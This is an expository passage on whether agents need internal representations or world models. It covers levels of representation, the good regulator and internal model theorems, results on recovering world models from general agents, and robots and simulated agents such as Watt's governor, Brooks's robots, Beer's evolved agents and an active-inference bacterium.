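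Two imaginary light-sensitive cells show how signals can determine whether an object is present even though no linear decoder can detect it correctly. One cell responds to the middle of a patch of table and the other to its edge, and each gives 1 for light and 0 for dark. A white mug on a dark table produces (1, 0), a dark mug on a white table produces (0, 1), and a bare table produces (0, 0) or (1, 1), so the two signals together always determine whether there is a mug. A linear decoder multiplies each signal by a fixed weight, adds the results and reports a mug if the total exceeds a threshold. The total for the bare dark table is zero, so the threshold must be zero or more to avoid reporting a mug there. To detect both mugs, each weight must exceed the threshold. But then the sum of the weights exceeds it too, so any linear decoder that gets the other three cases right wrongly reports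 a mug on the bare white table.

Suppose a later cell computes the size of the difference between the two signals. It gives 1 when there is a mug and 0 when there isn't, so a decoder can read the answer directly. This cell carries less information than the first two, because it no longer distinguishes a white mug from a dark one. Processing can never add information about the world, but it can make information easier to use. Baker and colleagues describe the visual system this way. In the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, linear decoders can recover properties of objects that they could not recover from the retina.

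At Level 1, both the retina and the inferotemporal cortex represent the mug's identity. At Level 2, only the cortex does, if a usable format means a linearly decodable one. Requiring linear decodability assumes something about what later stages can do. Every sighted person's brain contains a complicated nonlinear decoder for their own retina, so one could say that the retina represents objects for that person, much as an encrypted file is readable to whoever has the key.

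At Level 3 the answer depends on how strictly one defines use. Damage to the retina impairs mug recognition, but it also impairs the rest of vision. Evidence is more convincing when the effect matches the proposed content. Baker and colleagues cite such evidence for the fusiform face area, where electrical stimulation makes people see something face-like and damage impairs face recognition while sparing other visual abilities.

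### Which methods reach which level

A correlation between a neuron's firing and a stimulus establishes a representation only at Level 1. Decoding reaches Level 2, because the experimenter chooses both a relevant property and a simple type of decoder. Representational similarity analysis also reaches Level 2. Researchers show the same pictures to two systems, such as a person and an artificial network, and measure how much each system's internal states differ between each pair of pictures. If a mug and a cup produce similar states in both systems, and a mug and a dog produce different ones, the two systems seem to organise the information alike. Neither method shows that the brain or network uses the information the researcher has found, and some decodable information has no effect on behaviour.

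Reaching Level 3 usually takes an intervention, such as stimulating or silencing neurons, or changing the activations in a network. In model stitching, an intervention for comparing networks, researchers feed the internal states of one network into the later layers of another. If the second network still performs well, it can use the first one's states. Experimenters can sometimes infer use from behaviour alone. For example, frogs strike at a cardboard shape that moves like a worm, so their prey detection probably relies only on features the cardboard shares with worms.

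Level 3 also has drawbacks. Interventions on brains often affect whole regions, and showing that a state matters doesn't establish exactly what it represents, as the long argument over the frog illustrates. Strictly requiring that a state be used also excludes states that are not yet doing anything. For example, someone who has memorised a sentence in a foreign language by its sound cannot use it to understand anyone, but the memory may become useful as they learn the language.

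Favela and Machery's scenarios described a reliable correlation between brain activity and faces, which is all that Level 1 requires. Respondents who applied that standard should therefore have agreed that the activity represented faces. Most did not clearly agree, which suggests that they required more than correlation. Yet saying that the brain area had a role in a network, a step towards Level 3, made no measurable difference to their answers.

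The framework does not settle the dispute with radical enactivists, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that some philosophical projects need a stricter notion of representation than their levels provide.

They also ran an informal poll at a neuroscience conference in 2024, asking visitors to their poster to place a sticker showing the level at which they think about representation and the level at which they publish. Some thought at Level 3 but published at Level 2, or thought at Level 2 but published at Level 1. Nobody reported publishing at a higher level than the one at which they think.

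## Theorems about whether a successful agent must have a model

Another way to approach the dispute is to ask whether an agent needs a model of its surroundings to do well at some class of tasks. If it does, then any agent that does well at those tasks has a model, whatever scientists mean by "representation". Control theorists and AI researchers have been trying to prove such results since at least 1970. They define "model" in different ways, and some definitions are weak enough that simple objects, such as a doorstop, satisfy them.

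### The good regulator theorem

A regulator keeps some outcome steady despite disturbances, as a thermostat does with the temperature of a room. Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to have proved the title of their paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. A brain is a regulator that keeps an organism alive, so they thought the theorem would be the basis for a "theoretical neurology".

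Their proof concerns a system's state, the regulator's action, and the outcome the two produce together. A regulator succeeds if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible. Entropy measures how unpredictable the outcome is: H(Z) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log₂ *p*(*z*), where *p*(*z*) is the probability of outcome *z*. Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same.

Suppose the weather is equally likely to be cold, mild or hot, and a room stays comfortable only if a device heats it in cold weather, does nothing in mild weather and cools it in hot weather. Suppose also that the device responds correctly in mild and hot weather, but in cold weather it chooses at random between heating and doing nothing. The room is then comfortable five times in six and chilly one time in six, so the entropy of its condition is about 0.65 bits. If the device always heats the room in cold weather, the entropy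 falls to zero.

The general proof works in the same way. If a regulator sometimes responds to the same state with actions that lead to different outcomes, it could lower the entropy by always choosing the action whose outcome is already more common. An optimal regulator therefore never varies the outcome for a given state. It might still choose at random between two actions with the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby count that as unnecessary complexity. The simplest optimal regulator performs one action in each state, so its action is a mathematical function of the state, which is all they mean by calling the regulator a model.

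This is a much weaker claim than the title. Conant and Ashby concede that "not all optimal regulators are models of their regulands", since some are unnecessarily complex. A more serious problem is that a function can be constant. If the room is so well insulated that it stays comfortable with the device switched off, the simplest optimal device does nothing in any weather. Its action is still a function of the weather but carries no information about it. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) concludes that the result is really about random variables and entropy. It also repeats an example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350 degrees Fahrenheit, which would count as a good regulator because the outcome is so predictable.

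The proof also assumes that the regulator can observe the system's state directly. John Wentworth points out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that a regulator that merely copied its input to its output would then qualify as a model of a very complicated system. He repairs the proof for a regulator that has to work out the state from other evidence. The repaired proof shows that the regulator behaves *as if* it first worked out the state and then chose an action, but not that it carries out these steps internally.

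### The internal model principle

Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham developed a related result in control engineering, the internal model principle, in the mid-1970s. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) summarises it as saying that a controller can regulate perfectly against a class of disturbances only if it embeds a copy of whatever generates them. For example, a device that perfectly cancels the regular rolling of a ship must itself produce a signal with the rhythm of the waves.

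"Model" means more in the internal model principle than it did for Conant and Ashby, because the controller's states have to change in step with those of the environment. But the principle needs strong assumptions, which Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) spell out in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*. In the version they examine, the controller must eventually bring the system to its target from any starting point and keep it there. Once the system is on target, the controller must run by itself, without responding to the thing it controls. Each state of the environment must also correspond to exactly one state of the whole system. Baltieri and colleagues find this last assumption hard to motivate.

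The requirement most relevant to the dispute about representation is that the controller run by itself. Baltieri and colleagues note that this corresponds to what cognitive scientists call decouplability, which Gallagher doubts motor control has. They also note that many controllers lack it. A controller that has to hold a noisy system within some margin of its target, for example, must keep reacting to the noise. The principle assumes decoupling, so it can't show that skilled reaching involves a decoupled inner model.

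### Beliefs that an observer can attribute

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a theorem that covers every good regulator and needs almost no assumptions. They do this by redefining what it means to have a model, so that an agent has one if an observer can consistently interpret its states as beliefs about the environment.

They describe the agent and its environment as two machines that affect each other in discrete steps. The agent's state *x* determines its action. The action and the environment's state *y* then determine the environment's next state and the signal that reaches the agent's sensors. Finally, the agent moves to a new state that depends on *x* and the signal.

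An observer chooses a *good set*, which contains the pairs (*x*, *y*) that count as success. For a thermostat, these might be the pairs in which the room is between 19 and 25 degrees Celsius. A *regulating set* R is a non-empty set of pairs that lies inside the good set and is *forward-closed*, meaning that a system in R at one step is also in R at the next. An agent is a good regulator if such a set exists, because a system that starts in R stays in the good set forever.

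The *belief map* ψ assigns to each agent state *x* every environment state that R pairs with it:

ψ(*x*) = {*y* : (*x*, *y*) ∈ R}

The observer interprets an agent in state *x* as believing that the environment is in one of the states in ψ(*x*).

A simple example is a thermostat with two states, on and off. The room warms by one degree per step when the thermostat is on and cools by one degree per step when it is off. After each change, the sensor signals "hot" if the room is at 24 degrees or above, which switches the thermostat off, and "cold" if the room is at 20 or below, which switches it on. Otherwise the thermostat stays as it is. If the thermostat starts in the "on" state with the room at 20 degrees, the room warms to 24, the thermostat switches off, the room cools to 20, and the cycle repeats. The eight pairs of thermostat state and room temperature in this cycle form a regulating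 set, in which "on" goes with temperatures from 20 to 23 and "off" goes with temperatures from 21 to 24.

| State and attributed belief | Possible temperatures after acting | Signal | Temperatures still possible | New state and attributed belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On: 20–23 | 21–24 | None | 21–23 | On: 20–23 |
| On: 20–23 | 21–24 | "Hot" | 24 | Off: 21–24 |
| Off: 21–24 | 20–23 | None | 21–23 | Off: 21–24 |
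| Off: 21–24 | 20–23 | "Cold" | 20 | On: 20–23 |

The fourth column shows what a perfect reasoner would conclude from the earlier belief, the action and the signal. The new belief always includes those temperatures, but it may include others. After the "hot" signal, for example, a perfect reasoner would know that the room is at exactly 24 degrees, but the thermostat's new state corresponds to any temperature from 21 to 24. Virgo and colleagues allow this because a reasoner may forget information that it no longer needs. They require only that the new belief not exclude anything that is still possible.

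This always happens when R is forward-closed. If *y* is in ψ(*x*), then the pair (*x*, *y*) is in R. The next pair, (*x*′, *y*′), must then also be in R, so *y*′ is in ψ(*x*′). The states the agent now "believes" possible therefore include every environment state that could have come about. Conversely, any belief map that updates consistently corresponds to a forward-closed set. Because R lies inside the good set, the agent always "believes" that its goal is met.

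Virgo and colleagues stress that the observer supplies much of this interpretation. The observer has to decide where the agent ends and the environment begins, what the agent's goal is, and which regulating set to use. In the thermostat example, the largest regulating set pairs "on" with 19 to 24 degrees and "off" with 20 to 25. An observer who chose that set would attribute vaguer beliefs to the same thermostat. But the interpretation is not arbitrary, because it has to fit how the system changes.

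Like Egan's glosses, these beliefs must fit the causal facts but are not determined by them. They cannot be false while regulation is working, because ψ(*x*) includes every environment state that R pairs with *x*. If someone opens a window and the room drops to 15 degrees, the system is outside R. The thermostat switches on, and its attributed belief that the room is between 20 and 23 degrees is false, but only relative to the regulating set that the observer chose.

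The doorstop shows how little the theorem requires. A doorstop has only one state, so ψ assigns it the same belief at every step, namely that the door is somewhere in R. This belief updates consistently because a system in R stays in R. Virgo and colleagues call the interpretation trivial and doubt that anyone should take it seriously. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose states change as clues eliminate suspects, so that the attributed beliefs reflect what the detective has learned. Many simple agents, including some of Beer's, fall between the two. The theorem applies to all of them but does not measure how much of a model each one has.

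The theorem also covers agents that regulate only themselves, so an animal that keeps its body temperature within limits has, in this sense, a model of its surroundings. Virgo and colleagues think this may be closer to the enactivist idea that things have meaning for an organism because it has to stay alive than to the traditional idea of an inner model. They suggest that the good set could consist of all the states in which the organism still exists. The observer would then no longer choose the organism's goal, but might still have several regulating sets to choose from.

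### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) define a world model as a set of estimates of the probability that doing action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′, for every state, action and possible next state. They prove that if an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, anyone who can observe its choices can work out these probabilities. This challenges the roboticist Rodney Brooks's view that intelligent agents can use the world as its own best model.

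The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that each can be reached from every other, and that the probabilities never change. The agent sees the state of the environment and never acts at random. It takes instructions, which may be sequences of sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between such sequences. The length of the longest sequence is the goal's depth, *n*. An agent has a failure rate of at most *d* if its chance of achieving any goal up to that depth is at least 1 − *d* times that of the best possible agent. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the recovered probability is then at most

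√( 2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *d*)) )

If P is 0.5 and the failure rate *d* is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 for goals of depth 51 and 0.033 for goals of depth 501. Greater depth can make up for unreliability, since the bound at depth 501 is still only 0.1 when *d* is 0.9. The guarantee is weak for rare events, however. If P is 0.001, *d* is 0.1 and the depth *n* is 51, the error could be more than six times P, so an agent can meet the conditions while knowing little about unlikely outcomes.

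The proof relies on offering the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose a robot's grip on a mug succeeds 70 per cent of the time. Someone asks it to make ten attempts and either succeed at most *r* times or succeed more than *r* times. Each goal requires a different first action, so an observer can tell which one the robot has chosen. When *r* is 6, the chance of at most six successes is 0.35, so an optimal robot aims for more than six. When *r* is 7, the chance of at most seven successes is 0.62, so it switches to aiming for at most seven. An observer who sees the switch at 7 can estimate that the grip works about seven times in ten. A robot that chooses less reliably may switch slightly too early or too late, which makes the estimate less precise.

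Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of this procedure on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents did not meet the theorem's assumptions, because at every depth they failed completely at some goals. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals, at about the rate the theorem suggests.

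The theorem does not apply to a *myopic* agent, which pursues only goals it must achieve in the very next step. If a myopic robot can grip a mug with either hand and chooses the left, an observer learns only that the left hand is at least as likely to succeed. The probabilities might be 0.9 and 0.8, or 0.02 and 0.01. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can put any useful limit on a transition probability from such an agent's choices. Goals that involve repeated attempts reveal more because the best choice depends on how large the probability is, as well as on which action is better.

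This leaves room for enactivist accounts of many simple skills. Someone adjusting a grip from moment to moment may only need to make the next adjustment well. The theorem covers only agents that can pursue a large family of goals on request, so it does not show that everything beyond the next step requires a world model. An animal with a few fixed routines may not be such an agent.

### Random, short-sighted and single-minded agents

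Several researchers have since relaxed the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that sometimes act at random, provided their failure rate is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that chose between the two options by tossing a coin would always do at least half as well as the best agent, but its choices would reveal nothing about the probabilities.

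Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. Suppose the robot with the unreliable grip must choose between succeeding three times in a row and failing once. The chances are 0.343 and 0.3, so an optimal robot tries for three successes. If it needs four successes in a row, the chance falls to 0.240, and it chooses to fail once. An observer who knows only these two choices can work out that the grip succeeds between 68 and 72 per cent of the time.

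More surprisingly, the theorem also holds under partial observability, where the agent's observations may not reveal the true state of the environment, and even when every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof don't require the agent to find its way around. An agent that wanders at random will eventually reach the right state and perform the right action as many times as the goal requires, and there is no penalty for taking a long time. Only the first decision matters, when the agent chooses the more likely option. To choose correctly, it must know the probability in question, even though it may never be able to tell whether it has achieved its goal.

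Cifuentes acknowledges that this is odd. The result would fail if the goals were about what the agent observes instead of the hidden states, because an agent that saw the same thing everywhere could be optimal while knowing nothing about its environment. Goals about observations may be more relevant to animals, which presumably have to learn from what they can sense, but nobody has yet worked out how much of an environment one could recover from an agent with such goals.

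An agent with only one goal reveals less about its environment. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider an agent that maximises a single reward based on the states it visits. If the environment has *n* states (*n* no longer means depth) and the agent can choose among *m* actions in each, learning which policy is optimal provides exactly *n* log₂ *m* bits of information about the environment, assuming the observer starts with no idea which environment it is. For 20 states and five actions, that is about 46 bits. A full description of such an environment takes 1,900 independent probabilities, so the optimal policy reveals only a small part of it.

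The figure follows from the number of possible policies, which is *mⁿ*. Harwood and colleagues prove that each policy is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments, so finding out which one is optimal rules out all the other shares. Their result even covers agents that look only one step ahead, provided they might start in any state. This is compatible with what Richens and colleagues proved about myopic agents, because knowing the best action in every state gives information about the environment but does not determine any single probability.

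An older result by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt shows that agents must learn what causes what if they have to cope with changes to the environment itself. Richens and colleagues point out that pursuing many goals in an unchanging environment takes less knowledge, because the agent doesn't need to know which of two simultaneous changes caused the other.

### Recoverable models and internal ones

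The theorem of Richens and colleagues and Cifuentes's extensions of it are about policies, meaning which action an agent takes in each situation for each goal. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) observes that the meaning of "world model" is still ambiguous, and that even a policy can be seen as implicitly containing one. In principle, an enormous table listing the right action for every history and goal would satisfy the theorem. An observer could recover the transition probabilities from the table, even though no entry in it stood for any of them.

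In the example of the gripping robot, the observer chose the questions, noticed where the answers changed and calculated the probability. The forester who counts tree rings does something similar. But the rings don't affect what the tree does, whereas the robot's choices would be worse if they did not fit the probabilities. Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that a world model is encoded in the policy, not that the agent uses it for anything in particular, such as planning.

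They do argue that the model must also be encoded in a network's activations, because the activations determine what the network does. This is true of the activations taken together, across all the goals the network might be given. But each choice shows only whether one option is more likely than another, so the activations at any one moment need to contain enough information to make that choice, but not the probability itself. We would have to look inside a particular network to find out whether it has a state that stands for some feature of its environment, or whether it plans ahead, as some game-playing networks seem to.

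The recovered model also leaves little room for misrepresentation. The theorem recovers the environment's true probabilities, and an agent whose choices reflected very different probabilities would not meet the theorem's conditions. Richens and colleagues mention a variant in which the agent does well by the standards of its own model, even if that model is inaccurate. Their procedure then recovers the agent's model, including its mistakes. But this variant assumes that the agent has a model, which an enactivist would dispute.

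In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) come closer to proving something about internal states. Their agent works in one of several environments without being told which. Suppose two mugs look identical, but one is empty and the other is full of lead shot. The agent has nudged one of them and is about to lift it. It sees the same thing in both cases, but the full mug needs more force. Yamin and colleagues prove that if an agent does nearly as well as possible in both environments, its memory states at this point must differ between them, or at least be distributed differently.

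They also calculate how different the memories must be, using a measure that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Suppose the agent always reaches the point of lifting, a wrong lift loses one unit of value, and the agent falls short of the best possible performance by at most 0.1 units with either mug. If later losses count as much as earlier ones, the measure must be at least 0.8.

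This result concerns the agent's internal memory, but it requires only that the memory states differ, not that they contain a model of how mugs respond to lifting. Yamin and colleagues prove that one could decode such a model only if the memory also suffices to predict how well each action would serve a further set of goals, which test what happens in the next step. An agent can lift both mugs properly without meeting that condition.

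Wentworth gives conditions under which an optimal agent must store something much richer. The agent receives some information now and has to choose what to keep. Later information determines which of many tasks it faces, and the tasks are varied enough that any difference in what it should believe about the system would change the best action in at least one of them. If the agent also keeps as little information as possible, then what it keeps must be equivalent to the probabilities it ought to assign to the system's possible states. This is a model in a fairly ordinary sense. But the conditions are demanding, and the result depends on the requirement to store as little as possible. Without it, the agent could keep a record of everything it had observed and work out the probabilities only when it needed them.

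Even the memory that Yamin and colleagues describe carries useful information and affects what the agent does, which is enough for a representation at Baker and colleagues' Level 3. A radical enactivist could still call it mere readiness to pull harder. To decide whether this readiness can be *false*, we would want to know what happens if someone secretly swaps the mugs after the agent has nudged one. The theorem does not cover that case, because it assumes the environment stays the same until the agent has finished.

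## Robots and simulated agents built with and without models

Proofs about what successful agents must have do not show how any particular agent works. Built agents are easier to examine because their builders can inspect every part, so researchers on both sides of the dispute have built machines and simulations. Some perform tasks without anything that looks like a model, while others start with a model and show what an agent can learn with it.

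### A governor for a steam engine

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder used James Watt's centrifugal governor to illustrate how a mind might work without representations. A steam engine turns a flywheel, whose speed varies with steam pressure and load. The flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at its end. When the spindle speeds up, the arms swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. The engine then slows, the arms drop and the valve opens again.

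Van Gelder described the angle of the arms, θ, with an equation for its acceleration:

d²θ/dt² = (*n*ω)² cos θ sin θ − (*g*/*l*) sin θ − *r* dθ/dt

Here ω is the engine's speed, *n* the gearing between engine and spindle, *l* the length of the arms, *g* the strength of gravity and *r* the friction at the hinges. The three terms give the effects of rotation, gravity and friction. At a constant speed, the arms settle where (*n*ω)² cos θ equals *g*/*l*. Arms half a metre long settle at 44 degrees when the spindle turns 50 times a minute and at 60 degrees when it turns 60 times. But the angle and the speed continuously change each other, because the angle controls the valve and the valve affects the speed.

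Van Gelder contrasted Watt's governor with an imaginary computational one. It would measure the speed and compare it with the desired speed. If the two differed, it would measure the steam pressure, calculate how far to move the valve, and move it. Then it would start again. Watt's governor does the same job without any such sequence of steps.

The philosopher William Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998), argued that the angle of the arms in Watt's governor represents the engine's speed. On his account, a representation requires something to represent, a state that stands in for it, and a user of that state. In the governor, these are the engine's speed, the angle of the arms and the valve. The flywheel's speed cannot move a valve directly, so Watt added the arms to put the speed into a form the linkage could use.

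Van Gelder had objected that engineers explain the governor without mentioning representations. Bechtel replied that their explanations still depend on the arms' angle registering the spindle's speed, which is too obvious to need pointing out. Van Gelder had also argued that a correlation between angle and speed would not be enough for representation, and that the two do not correlate properly anyway, because the arms lag behind. If the load drops and the spindle speeds up from 50 to 60 turns a minute, the arms are at first still near 44 degrees, the angle for the old speed. Bechtel agreed that correlation is not enough, which is why he required a representation to have a user. He replied to the point about lag that a representation can be out of date and therefore partly wrong.

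Van Gelder's main argument was that representation is too simple a relationship to describe two things that constantly determine each other. Bechtel saw no conflict, since a state can stand in for something and also help change it. Most representations that guide action would have to do both. For example, the activity that stands for the mug's position helps produce a movement that changes that position.

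The governor meets the conditions for a Level 3 representation in Baker and colleagues' framework, because the angle carries information about the speed and the valve's position depends on it. The angle can also be wrong about the speed. If someone wedges the arms up, the valve closes as if the engine were running too fast, though calling this an error depends on what Watt designed the arms to do. Ramsey's complaint about relays also applies, since the equation and the linkage seem to explain the governor completely. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) suggests that people resist calling the angle a representation mainly because the governor's parts act on each other by force. A road sign, by contrast, affects drivers without pushing their cars.

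Van Gelder showed that a system can respond appropriately to changing conditions without symbols or step-by-step calculation, but not that such a system contains no stand-ins. Bechtel suspected that much of the opposition to representations was aimed at language-like ones, and he accepted that many tasks may not need those. The governor is also of little help in explaining how systems deal with absent things, because the engine acts on it throughout.

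### Robots that used the world as their model

Rodney Brooks applied a similar idea to robots. Earlier mobile robots typically used their sensors to build a model of a room, planned a route through the model, and then followed it. In *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), Brooks instead described robots made of layers, each of which connected sensors to motors and produced a complete behaviour.

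In the lowest layer of one robot, Allen, sonar readings acted like repulsive forces, so the robot moved away from anything that came too close. The next layer made it wander by choosing a new direction at random every few seconds. A third made it look for distant places and head towards them. Higher layers could override lower ones, but the lower ones kept running, so a robot on its way to the far side of a room would still swerve to avoid a person. No central model combined the information from all the layers.

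Another robot from Brooks's laboratory, Herbert, collected drinks cans from people's offices. Its hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, and the arm then drew back. The arm did not need a message that the robot had found a can. If a person put a can between the fingers, the robot would take it just as readily. Brooks concluded that explicit models get in the way of simple intelligent behaviour, and that using the world as its own model works better.

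These robots are good evidence for the mild enactivist claim that useful behaviour does not require a detailed inner picture. Because they kept checking the room, they also avoided collisions caused by an out-of-date map. However, they had internal states, including timers and the direction Allen had most recently chosen. Brooks denied that these amounted to a model of the world, but a defender of action-oriented representations could agree and still call the chosen direction a directive state.

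### An agent that evolved to catch circles

A designer who wants to avoid representations may leave them out even where they would help. Randall Beer, a cognitive scientist who studies simulated animals, reduced this problem by using an evolutionary algorithm to design the agent's network. The algorithm repeatedly made random changes to the network's parameters and favoured the versions that performed best.

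In Beer's 2003 study, the agent moved left and right along the bottom of a simulated space while objects fell towards it. It had to catch circles and avoid diamonds. It sensed the distance to an object along seven fixed rays, and a small network turned those signals into movement. The evolved agent first moved underneath the object, then scanned it by moving from side to side. Eventually it stayed beneath a circle or moved away from a diamond.

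Beer explained this behaviour, a kind of categorisation, by following how the network, the agent's body and the falling object changed together, rather than by pointing to a circle detector in the network. The agent's scanning movements altered the signals from its rays, which in turn altered its next movement. The agent committed to one response gradually as the object fell; it did not first identify the object and then decide what to do.

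In the commentary *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, Clark called the work a "tour de force". He saw it partly as a way of building intuitions and partly as an attempt to show that the approach could explain behaviour that seems to need a more traditional analysis. Zednik (2011) argued that Beer's explanation identifies parts of the system and what they do, and so explains a mechanism even though it uses the mathematics of dynamical systems. If Zednik is right, using this mathematics does not commit anyone to van Gelder's view that such systems cannot be divided into working parts.

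In 2015 Beer and Paul Williams studied one such agent, which had evolved to respond to the relative sizes of two objects, one falling after the other. This task is harder to handle by coupling alone, because the first object has gone by the time the agent can respond. Something about the agent, such as the state of its network or its position, must still depend on how big that object was. Beer and Williams traced how information about the sizes moved through the system and combined in the agent's response. They also analysed the agent as a dynamical system, which showed how its states changed and why the timing of those changes mattered.

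The two analyses were compatible. In *Information and dynamics in brain-body-environment systems*, Beer describes information theory and dynamical systems theory as mathematical lenses for studying any system. Finding information in the agent is therefore consistent with the dynamical account, which does not itself rule out representations in the agent. In a later essay, *On the Proper Treatment of Dynamics in Cognitive Science*, Beer adds that the idea of a dynamical system alone is too weak to be a scientific theory of anything.

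The agent's memory of the first object affects its behaviour, and altering that memory could presumably make the agent respond wrongly. The memory is therefore a better candidate for a representation than anything in Watt's governor, which responds only to an engine that is still acting on it.

### A simulated bacterium that learns a model

An action-oriented model keeps only what matters for the agent's own actions and may be inaccurate elsewhere. Tschantz, Seth and Buckley (2020), in *Learning action-oriented models through active inference*, investigated how an agent could learn such a model. This is difficult because the agent must act to learn, but while its model is poor it may choose actions that keep it from improving the model.

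Active inference is a theory, developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, on which perception, learning and action all reduce a quantity called *free energy*. An agent has a *generative model*, a set of probabilities for how hidden conditions produce its observations. It also has a current estimate, Q, of those conditions. If *x* stands for the hidden conditions and *o* for what the agent observes, then free energy is

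F = D[Q(*x*) ‖ P(*x*|*o*)] − ln P(*o*)

The first term measures how far the agent's estimate is from the one supported by the model and the observation together. The second is large when the observation is improbable under the model. An agent can reduce free energy by improving its estimate or by acting to get observations that are probable under its model.

To choose an action, the agent considers the free energy it expects afterwards. In the simulation, the negative of this expected free energy was

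information value + (1/10) × goal value

*Information value* is how much the agent expects to learn from the action about the consequences of its actions. *Goal value* is the average of ln P(*o*) over the observations the agent expects. The agent starts with a high P(*o*) for the observations it is supposed to seek, so in this theory a preference takes the form of an expectation. Tschantz and colleagues added the factor of one tenth to keep the two values in a similar range.

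Their agent was loosely based on the bacterium *E. coli*, which finds food by following chemical gradients. At each step it could *run*, moving one unit forwards, or *tumble*, turning to face a random direction. It observed only whether it was facing up or down the gradient, and it preferred to face up. Its model contained the probabilities of facing up or down at the next step, given the current direction and the chosen action. The model did not include the agent's position or the location of the chemical's source.

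Suppose that the preferred observation has a probability of 0.9 in the model and the other has 0.1. An agent facing up the gradient believes that running will keep it facing up 95 per cent of the time, and that tumbling will leave it facing up half the time. The goal value of running is 0.95 ln 0.9 + 0.05 ln 0.1, or about −0.22. For tumbling it is about −1.20. Running has the higher value, so the agent will run unless it expects to learn considerably more by tumbling.

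Tschantz and colleagues compared four strategies for choosing actions during learning, in which agents used goal value and information value together, goal value alone, information value alone, or random choice. They trained 300 models for each strategy and length of learning. They then placed each agent at a random point 400 units from the source and let it act for 1,000 steps without further learning. In this test, all the agents chose actions using both values, so any difference in performance came from the models they had learned.

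Tschantz and colleagues measured each model's accuracy by comparing it with a model of the same structure that had unlimited data about every action in every state. In a separate test after 4,000 learning steps, they counted an agent as failing unless it got more than 50 units closer to the source.

| How the agent chose actions while learning | Distance from the source in the main test | Accuracy of the model | Failed after 4,000 learning steps |
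|---|---|---|---|
| Both values | Consistently close, after the least learning | Lower than with information value alone or random action | None |
| Goal value alone | Little better than with an untrained model | Lowest | 36% |
| Information value alone | Closer after longer learning | Highest, about equal to random | None |
| At random | Closer after longer learning | Highest, about equal to information value alone | None |

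The agents that used both values had the most useful models but not the most accurate ones. They spent most of their time running up the gradient, so they learned more than any other group about the effects of doing that. They learned much less about running down the gradient or about tumbling. When Tschantz and colleagues made the agents prefer lower concentrations instead, the agents learned most about running down the gradient.

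The models of agents that pursued only the goal were even more specialised. After 300 learning steps, they were the least accurate overall but the best at predicting the results of the actions their own agents chose. Predicting those results well did not help an agent that kept choosing the wrong action. One such agent tumbled continually, even when it was facing up the gradient, because its model wrongly implied that tumbling was more likely than running to keep it facing that way.

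The earlier calculation shows how this happens. If the agent believes that running will keep it facing up only 30 per cent of the time, the goal value of running is about −1.64, compared with −1.20 for tumbling. An agent that considers only its goal therefore tumbles. It then learns only about tumbling, so its false belief about running never changes. Tschantz and colleagues call this a "bad bootstrap". Extending the learning period to 10,000 steps made no difference.

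Information value can get the agent to stop tumbling. After many tumbles, the agent has little left to learn from another one. With the factor of one tenth, tumbling's goal value is only 0.044 higher than running's, so the agent will try running once it offers at least that much more information than tumbling. Tschantz and colleagues gave one of the failed models to an agent that used both values. This agent tumbled for about 900 steps, then ran, learned that running kept it facing up the gradient, and kept running.

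### Whether the inaccuracy helped

Tschantz and colleagues conclude that their agents succeeded not only in spite of their inaccurate models but because of the inaccuracy. The first part of this claim is well supported, but the second is less convincing. The agents learned quickly because they concentrated on the most relevant action, and the errors elsewhere were a side effect of having less data. Nothing in the results suggests that correcting those errors afterwards would have made the agents worse at finding the source. The random and information-seeking agents had more accurate models and also learned to find it, but they took longer.

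Tschantz and colleagues have another reason for the claim. The agent starts out expecting to face up the gradient most of the time, which is false unless the agent acts to make it true. They count this expectation as a misrepresentation that makes adaptive behaviour possible. But the agent changes its direction to fit the expectation, so the expectation works as a goal. It is more natural to give it directive content, like that of a shopping list, which does not misrepresent a bag that is still empty.

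The failed agent's belief about running is a much clearer misrepresentation. It has a definite meaning in the model, it is false, and it explains why the agent keeps tumbling. It is also a simple example of a pragmatic representation, because it is about the consequences of the agent's own action. The agent looks only one step ahead, so an observer could not use Richens and colleagues' theorem to recover these probabilities from its choices, but a programmer can read them directly from its memory.

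This shows that such representations are possible, but not that real bacteria have them. Tschantz and colleagues built the model's probabilities and sparse structure into the agent, and they say the model is not a realistic account of how bacteria move. A bacterium could behave in much the same way by following a fixed rule to run when the concentration is rising and tumble when it is falling, without needing to predict the result of either action.

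Other agents have learned more of this structure for themselves. In *Inference of affordances and active motor control in simulated agents*, Scholz, Gumbsch and colleagues (2022) trained a network to predict how an agent's position would change after each action. One part of the network turned what was visible nearby into a short code, and another used the code to make the prediction. The researchers did not specify what the code should represent, but after training it reflected how the terrain and obstacles at each place affected the agent's movements. The agent could use it to plan routes in new environments. Scholz and colleagues call the result an affordance map, although they define an affordance more broadly than Gibson did, as anything in the environment that locally influences what an action does.

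### Affordances as pairs of states and actions

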